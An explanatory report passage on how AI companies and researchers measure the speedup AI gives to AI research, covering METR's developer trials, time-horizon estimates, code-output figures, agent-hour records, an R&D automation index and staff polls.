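The speed of experiments is also limited. More chips allow more experiments at once, but many steps within an experiment must wait for earlier ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and a researcher who thinks 50 times faster still has to wait for the result. Companies can avoid some of this wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much they can improve it that way.

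These limits also affect whether a speedup would compound as better AIs built still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15%. They consider a fourfold gain over 16 points very likely an overestimate, and even that comes to about 9% a point. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour makes algorithmic progress only 2.15 times as fast, or about 5% a point over the same 16 points.

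Trammell adds that even if research is productive enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, parallelisation technology must keep up with the growing number of AI researchers. If it improves more slowly than their number grows, the acceleration could be slower, or progress could settle at a faster but steady rate.

### The parameters in dispute

People who expect automated research to make progress 20 times faster and people who expect it to go only twice as fast can agree on how much labour AI will provide but disagree about what that labour can do with a given amount of compute. At the speedups companies report today, the labour exponent matters most. Over Greenblatt's range of 0.3 to 0.7, a labour speedup of 4 could make overall progress anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. σ becomes decisive only when labour grows many times over, and its value depends largely on whether small experiments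 can predict what will work in the largest models. The value of extra headcount matters most to forecasts that rely on millions of AI researchers rather than very fast ones.

AI companies could measure some of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which they mostly duplicate one another's work. A cheaper option from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If Greenblatt's exponents are right and effective labour grows with the square root of headcount, managers should report about 21% more progress with twice the researchers and 37% more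 with twice the compute.

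## Controlled experiments: people with AI, and AI alone

Researchers can measure a speedup fairly directly by comparing people who work with AI to people who have to work without it. They can learn about the removal test only by letting AIs work without people. METR has tried both kinds of experiment, and the first has become much harder to run now that developers depend on agents.

### The 2025 trial

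*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported METR's first randomised trial. The participants were 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

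Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A 20% cut would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they actually worked about 0.84 times as fast. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues said that AI might still speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

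The models in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of current tools. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more relevant today, because it casts doubt on any survey that asks people how much AI speeds them up. The trial also showed that output counts can be misleading. For tasks of the same expected length, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code but took 19% more time. They therefore wrote roughly a quarter more code per hour but finished their tasks more slowly.

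### Why the follow-up was hard to run

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
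| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include no change, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

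If developers withhold a few tasks from a trial, they can hide nearly all of a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 by hand. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 2.8 times. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial shows no speedup.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users would probably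 decline to take part.

### Work that a fixed list leaves out

A trial in which everyone cooperated would still miss part of what AI changes. METR had developers list their tasks before a coin flip determined whether they could use AI, because otherwise those with AI could seem more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. But people who may have to do a task by hand will mostly list tasks worth doing by hand, which leaves out much of what people do with agents.

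Such a trial would miss the threefold gain in the value of work by the team of four whose coding became nine times faster, and would show only the 1.8-fold speedup on its old week. A fixed list of tasks leaves out work that people would not have done without AI. METR looked at eight code changes by one of its staff and found that such work made up about half of the total, measured by the time it would have taken without AI.

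Timing tasks doesn't show how much the extra work is worth. In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

METR also suspects that its 2025 trial understated what AI could do because the developers worked on one task at a time. Among its own staff, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5, though that person may have used the extra agents for less valuable work.

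### Comparing two AIs instead

METR has since tried an experiment in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight with Opus 4.6, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

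The pilot compares against work with Opus 4.6 and doesn't show how much that model had already helped, so it can't give the total speedup over working without AI. A series of such comparisons could still track how the speedup grows once hardly anyone remembers working without AI. Like the earlier trials, the pilot doesn't measure changes in what people choose to do. Its task also has a clear numerical goal, which makes it unusually well suited to AI.

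### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI can do alone is the time horizon, which uses people only to time the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR updates the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses over a hundred software tasks and also gives an 80% horizon.

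METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its basic form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The formula doesn't include how long the AI takes.

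Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR estimates of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By June 2026, Anthropic was citing a METR estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the longest horizon METR could measure without new tasks.

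The recent figures are very rough. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and so had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Cotra adds in Planned Obsolescence that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The estimates also depend on the method. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

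Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either, which matters to forecasters who extend the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

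*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's attempt to catch up with the models. METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker where judgement mattered. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

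### From a task to a project

A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do 12 hours of someone's job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a computer can score every task in the original set, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee makes a similar point about workplaces, where tasks blend into each other, goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether a job was done well. The models look less impressive on more realistic work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

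Even if the tasks were perfectly realistic, an agent's horizon would not be enough to calculate the speedup, which also depends on how long a researcher spends instructing the agent and checking its results. Suppose a researcher hands over tasks that take 12 hours by hand, the agent succeeds at half of them, and the researcher redoes the failures. If instructing and checking take 2 hours per task, the average task takes the researcher 8 hours, a speedup of 1.5. If they take 6 hours, the average is 12 hours and there is no gain, even though the horizon is the same.

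The removal test is even harder, because nobody is left to redo failed tasks. If a project consists of ten 12-hour tasks in a row, each depending on the one before, and failures are independent, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes would do much better, but tests of isolated tasks don't measure how well they can do this over weeks of work.

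### Agents and researchers on the same problem

METR first compared AI agents directly with human AI researchers in 2024. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, used seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a piece of code for an AI chip or predicting how a model's performance changes with its size. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview got the same starting solutions, computers and way of scoring their progress.

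With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did. Most of these solutions achieved nothing, but a few were excellent, and on one problem both models beat all nine experts who attempted it.

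For the 32-hour result, Wijk and colleagues took the best of several experts' separate eight-hour attempts, so part of the experts' lead comes from having several people to choose from. It is also unclear when agents would have overtaken the experts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, found no later results for the test.

Progress on a similar problem has been very fast since then. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't measure how much faster research gets.

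Anthropic has also given agents something closer to a whole project. The question was whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the two scores. Claude agents working in parallel and sharing their findings closed 97%. If the two scores were 60 and 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

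The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is the closest of these studies to a removal test. But they worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long, and nobody knows how far the researchers would have got with the same time and money. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so their high score didn't quite mean they had solved the problem.

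Agents do much worse when they have no score to aim at. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' own authors, who judged the results, rejected both attempts. Among other failings, the agents misjudged what would be worth publishing and were bad at backing out of dead ends. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8 and reports that a repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

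Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge other people's work on their own question harshly, but the agents' difficulties are similar to those in METR's newer tasks. An agent that can score each idea numerically can try many bad ones and discard them. Without a score, it needs the judgement that people supplied in Anthropic's experiment when they wrote the scoring rules.

### Choosing the next step

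Anthropic tried to test part of this judgement directly. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate questions such as why a training run kept crashing. It gave various Claude models the work up to a certain point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

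Anthropic picked all 129 moments because the researcher had gone on to take a detour, so a model could often win just by avoiding that detour. These figures therefore don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

A fair comparison requires knowing how often researchers go wrong. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when they do and 20% when they don't, it would win most comparisons overall only if researchers went wrong at more than about two thirds of all moments. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models faced the same moments, but there were 129 of them, so each figure could easily be off by eight points.

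A model that makes better decisions than researchers where they tend to go wrong could speed them up a good deal by giving a second opinion. Whether it could replace them depends more on how well it decides where they already choose well, because it would have to make those choices too.

To measure the speedup and run the removal test together, an experiment would need people with AI, people without it, and AI alone to work on the same project for months. None of these experiments did this. Judging by METR's experience, people without AI would be the hardest group to recruit.

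## Records of real work inside companies

AI companies' own records avoid the recruitment problem, because nobody has to give up AI to produce them. They cover months of real projects, including work that no researcher would have put on a list for a trial. Their weakness is that a company can usually compare its staff only with its staff in earlier years, when the projects, the people and the supply of chips were different.

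### Eight times as much code

The simplest record is the amount of code people merge. Anthropic reports that the amount per engineer hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

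Kwa tried to work out how much it overstates the gain. The constant-elasticity formula gives a labour speedup *U* if one knows *g*, the factor by which AI increases the code a person produces in an hour of coding. Anthropic had published a different number, *M*, the factor by which each person's total code increased. The two differ because people change how much of their day they spend on code. If people divide their time as well as possible, the two are related by

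*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

With *M* equal to 8, this equation and the earlier formula determine both *g* and *U* for any value of σ, which measures how well code and other work can replace each other. Kwa assumed that people had spent half their time on code before AI, that AI sped up nothing else, and that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Labour speedup |
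|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The speedup barely changes across the rows, although they describe very different companies. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people must have moved most of their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code in the remaining time, they must have had extremely fast agents, and they now have many more hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people have moved nearly all their time into coding, so the agents don't need to be as fast.

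Kwa also shows why the two cases agree so closely. For a fixed *M*, a higher σ makes the extra code worth more, by an amount that grows with (ln *M*)²/2. It also implies that people gave up more of their other work, and that loss grows with ln *M*. The two effects cancel when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happened to be very close to this.

The amount of code also limits what σ can be. At σ = 0, people could use at most twice as much code as before, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. At σ = 0.3, they would spend only 3.5% of their time on coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low, so he puts σ at 0.5 or more.

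The estimate is much more sensitive to how people spent their time before AI. Kwa set the share at one half because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. At σ = 1, a share of 30% would give a speedup of 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3.

### What a line of code is worth

The easiest assumption to doubt is that new code is as good as old code, and Kwa gives three ways it could be wrong.

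AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial did some tasks with AI and some without, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person by that leaves a 4.4-fold increase. He doubts that verbosity accounts for more than a factor of about two, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. The later rise to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level therefore can't come mainly from replacing human code with wordier AI code.

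People may also be writing code that hardly helps. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs, a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics just to make one check. Such code still has some value if people are choosing sensibly. If someone can produce it 25 times as fast as by hand and chooses to do so instead of writing important code, they must think that the amount that would take an hour by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of important coding.

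The third possibility is that some people write code with agents because it is fun, even when thinking would be more useful. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity probably inflates the count by a roughly constant factor.

To allow for some of this, he built a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. If low-stakes code becomes 27 times faster, for example, high-stakes code becomes only three times faster. This lowers the speedup to between 2.3 and 2.7, and correcting for verbosity as well lowers it to about 2. Overall, he guesses that coding agents alone give a speedup of about 2.5. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

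Nate Rush, who co-wrote METR's 2025 trial, thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5-fold than eightfold. The square-root rule then gives a speedup of only 1.6. Rush also worried about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past year, so the average can change as people start or stop coding. Anthropic could check the disputed facts, for instance by having people grade a random sample of old and new code.

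### Forty-five times as much code

By the third quarter of 2026, the daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The rise from 8 times to 45 times in one quarter is far steeper than any before it. Part of it could come from a change in what the company counts, since the June essay described code merged per active contributor and the filing describes code contributed per engineer.

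Even if the count is the same, Kwa's method no longer gives a single answer. The following figures keep his assumptions and change only *M*:

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550x | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 116x | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 45x | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 27x | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 23x | 96% | 12.2 |

When people produced eight times as much code, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 gave speedups within a few per cent of each other. Now that they produce 45 times as much, the same values give speedups that differ more than threefold. The extra value that a higher σ gives to code and the loss of other work nearly cancelled at eightfold output. At 45-fold output, the first is almost twice the second because it contains a square. Near σ = 1, raising σ by 0.1 changes the estimate by about 0.2% at eightfold output and by about 9% at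 45-fold output.

Kwa rejected σ = 0.3 because it implied that people spend almost no time coding. By the same standard, an increase to 45 times would also rule out σ = 0.5 and imply a speedup of about 5 times or more. But that standard is becoming doubtful. One employee Anthropic quoted in June had written no code for about five months. If an engineer describes a goal in a paragraph and an agent works on it overnight, 550 times as much code per hour of the engineer's attention no longer sounds absurd.

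Poor code could still explain a lot, though probably not everything. The speedup would be below 2 at σ = 1 only if the real increase were less than fourfold, which would require a new line to be worth less than an eleventh of an old one. Rush's corrections together come to a factor of about three, and if they still apply, the speedup is 3.9. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they do, and a company whose code output rose more than fivefold in a quarter may well be merging a lot of code it doesn't need.

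Code output gives no evidence about the removal test, because the same 45-fold increase could come from agents that choose their own projects or from agents that would stop within an hour without new instructions.

### Hours of agent work

Agent use is in some ways a better record for that purpose, because a company can see what people asked for and when they stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives such records for its research organisation. Before June 2026, the organisation's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This total, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, includes agents that run at the same time and the further agents they start.

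Runtime is a poor measure of output, because an agent that spends six hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends six hours solving the problem. If an agent-hour were worth an hour of an ordinary colleague's time, the organisation would have the equivalent of 4.1 times its staff, and if output grows with the square root of headcount, the labour speedup would be 2.0. The speedup would be 1.1 if an agent-hour were worth a tenth as much, and 5.7 if it were worth ten times as much.

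OpenAI also reports that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be about $150,000 and $1.75 million. This spending suggests that researchers find agents useful, or at least that the company is willing to let them use agents this heavily. Use is also uneven, so an average speedup for the whole organisation would combine people who run a few agents with people who run many.

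OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share.

A count of tokens probably makes planning look smaller than it is. Deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence, while carrying out the project takes thousands of lines. So the small share alone doesn't prove that people do the planning. OpenAI separately says that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

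The company also had a model judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, wherever it could establish the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This is good evidence against the idea that the work could continue without people, but much weaker evidence against a large speedup. If an agent does six hours of work and a researcher spends two minutes pointing out that it is looking at the wrong dataset, the researcher's time on that task falls by a factor of 180. The task might still fail without those two minutes. Even the tasks that needed no intervention don't show that people are unnecessary, because a person chose each task and wrote the request.

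Success rates from different companies are comparable only if they treat interventions the same way. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. Many of OpenAI's successes would count as failures under that rule. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge which sessions succeed.

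One smaller record comes close to a removal test. OpenAI says several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and the company doesn't know of any other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers seem to have stopped needing much of their colleagues' help with this narrow kind of work, though the colleagues are still there for whatever the agents can't solve.

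OpenAI's count of experiments is harder to interpret. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025, and it doesn't separate out the effect of that increase. Such counts can also stay high while the most important work slows down. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its most advanced models, because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the analysed training runs used 59% less compute on models of that class. Researchers made up about 85% of the difference by putting more compute into other models, so the total hardly changed.

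### Who leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure directly how far people remain in charge. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, with levels labelled AL0 to AL5. The line between AL3 and AL4 matters most for the headline figure. Epoch AI defines AL3 as the level where AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At AL4, the person only supervises and approves.

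*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Anthropic arranged the tasks in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the work in these categories was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

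In the August figures from this method, Claude led 26% of the work, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5 (full autonomy).

Besides the obvious concern about using Claude to rate Claude, the records leave out some of the work people do. An agent's transcript includes everything it does, while a researcher who changes their mind about a project on the walk home leaves at most a short message the next day. A sample of written records will therefore tend to overrepresent agents' work relative to people's thinking. Having people rate a random part of the sample would test Claude's accuracy as a judge, but it would not recover work that nobody wrote down.

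The result of an index like this can also change several times over depending on how its categories are weighted. Suppose that Claude led 98 of the 378 narrowest categories, or 26%, and that each of these took an hour a week while each of the others took five. Claude would then lead less than 7% of the hours. If the hours were reversed, it would lead 64%. The rise from less than 1% in February is more informative than the level, as long as the weights and the judge stay the same. But the share can also rise suddenly without a sudden change in ability. If most tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have been enough for many of them to reach it.

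A task can reach AL4 even if the agent takes longer than a person would have, and a task can remain at AL3 after AI has made it ten times faster. Even so, people readily read the index as a measure of speed. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

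Amdahl's law can't convert the 26% into a speedup either. Under the generous assumptions that the 26% is a share of people's old hours, that the work Claude leads now takes no human time, and that nothing else has changed, the speedup is 1.35. But Claude also collaborates on about another 64% of the work. If that part goes twice as fast, the speedup is 2.4, and if it goes five times as fast, the speedup is 4.4, so the result depends mostly on work outside the 26%. The 26% also isn't a share of old hours, because Anthropic sampled tasks from July 2026, when its staff were already doing many things they would not have done by hand.

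The index is more informative about the removal test, but an AL4 rating doesn't settle whether a task could continue without its supervisor. Some supervisors approve whatever the agent produces, so removing them would change nothing, while others catch one fatal mistake a week. They can't check every step, because Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to Mint. Automatic monitors screen these decisions for dangerous behaviour and refer only about 50 of the most urgent cases a week to people. That figure indicates how little human attention the safety monitoring takes, but it doesn't measure how much the research needs.

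The absence of any work at AL5 is equally ambiguous, because a company may require a person's approval for safety reasons long after the AI has stopped needing it. The index would then record no full autonomy even if the AI could do the work alone.

### Pull requests, releases and downloads

Records of finished products come closer to showing the value of the work, which is what a labour speedup is supposed to measure. The best such data come from ordinary software.

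*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the firm later undid did not rise, so the developers probably did not meet the target by producing large amounts of broken code.

The study doesn't show that employees produced twice as much value. When an employer asks for twice the output, people have a reason to split one change into two or to propose changes they would previously have skipped. A useless change that works is also unlikely to be reverted. The study is more informative about how work shifts to review, since people have to check all those changes. Anthropic says that human code review also became a bottleneck as its staff pushed more code. It now has an automated reviewer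 read every proposed change. When it ran that reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past website failures. Automated review could save some human effort, but a tool that misses about two thirds of such bugs can't replace human reviewers.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

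The gap is a rough check on Kwa's method. Under the square-root rule, 2.8 times as much coding activity should produce about 1.7 times as much output, but releases were only 1.3 times as high. To fit both numbers at σ = 1, coding would have to be about a quarter of the work that goes into a release, instead of half. If the same share applied at Anthropic, eight times the code would give a labour speedup of 1.7, and 45 times the code would give 2.6.

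Those figures are probably too low for AI research, where code for an experiment is useful even if nobody releases it. The comparison also uses the largest increase in coding activity that the study found, and a release can contain more than it used to. But if developers had been turning their extra code into useful products at the old rate, releases and downloads would probably still have risen much more.

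This also makes the growth in raw activity across the industry look less impressive. Anthropic notes that people made about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) on the software platform GitHub in 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, roughly 14 times the average weekly rate in 2025. It is very unlikely that the amount of useful software people were getting grew by as much.

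### Records that would settle more

METR's study of its own staff's transcripts estimated how long the work would have taken a person, so wordy code didn't inflate its results as it does code counts. But gains ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold among only seven people, which suggests that a company's average is a poor guide to any one researcher's gain.

Better records of researchers' time would help more than better records of code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several kinds of metric for AI companies, including operational ones, such as how researchers divide their time, and organisational ones, such as the split of R&D spending between capital and labour. It argues that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but several can make up for one another's weaknesses.

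A 45-fold increase in code output is, on its own, consistent with a labour speedup of either 3.7 or 12.2 times. But the first figure would be right only if engineers spent 4% of their time coding, and the second only if they spent 96%. Even a crude time survey would be enough to tell these apart, though whoever ran it would have to decide whether writing instructions for an agent counts as coding, since that may now be most of what coding involves.

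The split of a company's spending between salaries and compute is more relevant to whether people are still needed. If a company could replace researchers with agents, it would presumably spend less on salaries and more on compute. But the split could also change because chips became more expensive or the company decided to train a larger model, so interpreting it would also require data on headcount and the hours people spend supervising agents.

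*Measuring AI R&D Automation* acknowledges that some of these figures may be too sensitive to publish and suggests sharing them only with governments or outside auditors. METR has tried this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, after an 11-week investigation, METR concluded that people still controlled the research and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

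## Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps

A company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them. A poll takes a minute to answer, and staff can account for thinking and conversations that leave no written record. But they have to compare a real week with an imagined one without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

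### Anthropic's fourfold gain

The most disputed estimate comes from a poll that Anthropic held in March 2026, while its research staff were trying out Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the result in April in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, as the "productivity uplift" that technical staff experienced compared with having no AI assistance. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. In June, Anthropic wrote that the median of 130 respondents estimated they had produced about four times as much output as they would have without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

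The April wording could refer to any of the quantities Greenblatt distinguishes, except the fraction of work done by AI. It would be unnatural to read the June wording as referring to parallel labour, because it is about output rather than headcount. But the team of four whose coding became nine times faster could still answer 1.8 for the time its old tasks take, 3 for the value of a week's research, 5 for the time its present tasks take, or 9 for the amount of code it writes.

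Anthropic asked only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, presumably to leave out work that people do only because AI makes it easy. But extra tasks within those projects still count. The team of four has only one project, so all its code counts, including code it would never have written by hand.

The limit to core projects may also leave out much of the week. If those projects take half of someone's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, a fourfold gain on the projects lets them finish their old week's work only 1.6 times as fast. The square-root rule converts the same fourfold gain into a labour speedup of 2.

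Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) gave the full question from an informal Slack poll of staff. It asked how much AI had sped up their work output over the past week, meaning how much more they had produced. Staff were to estimate quickly and choose from eight answers: no gain, 1.25×, 1.5×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, and 20× or more.

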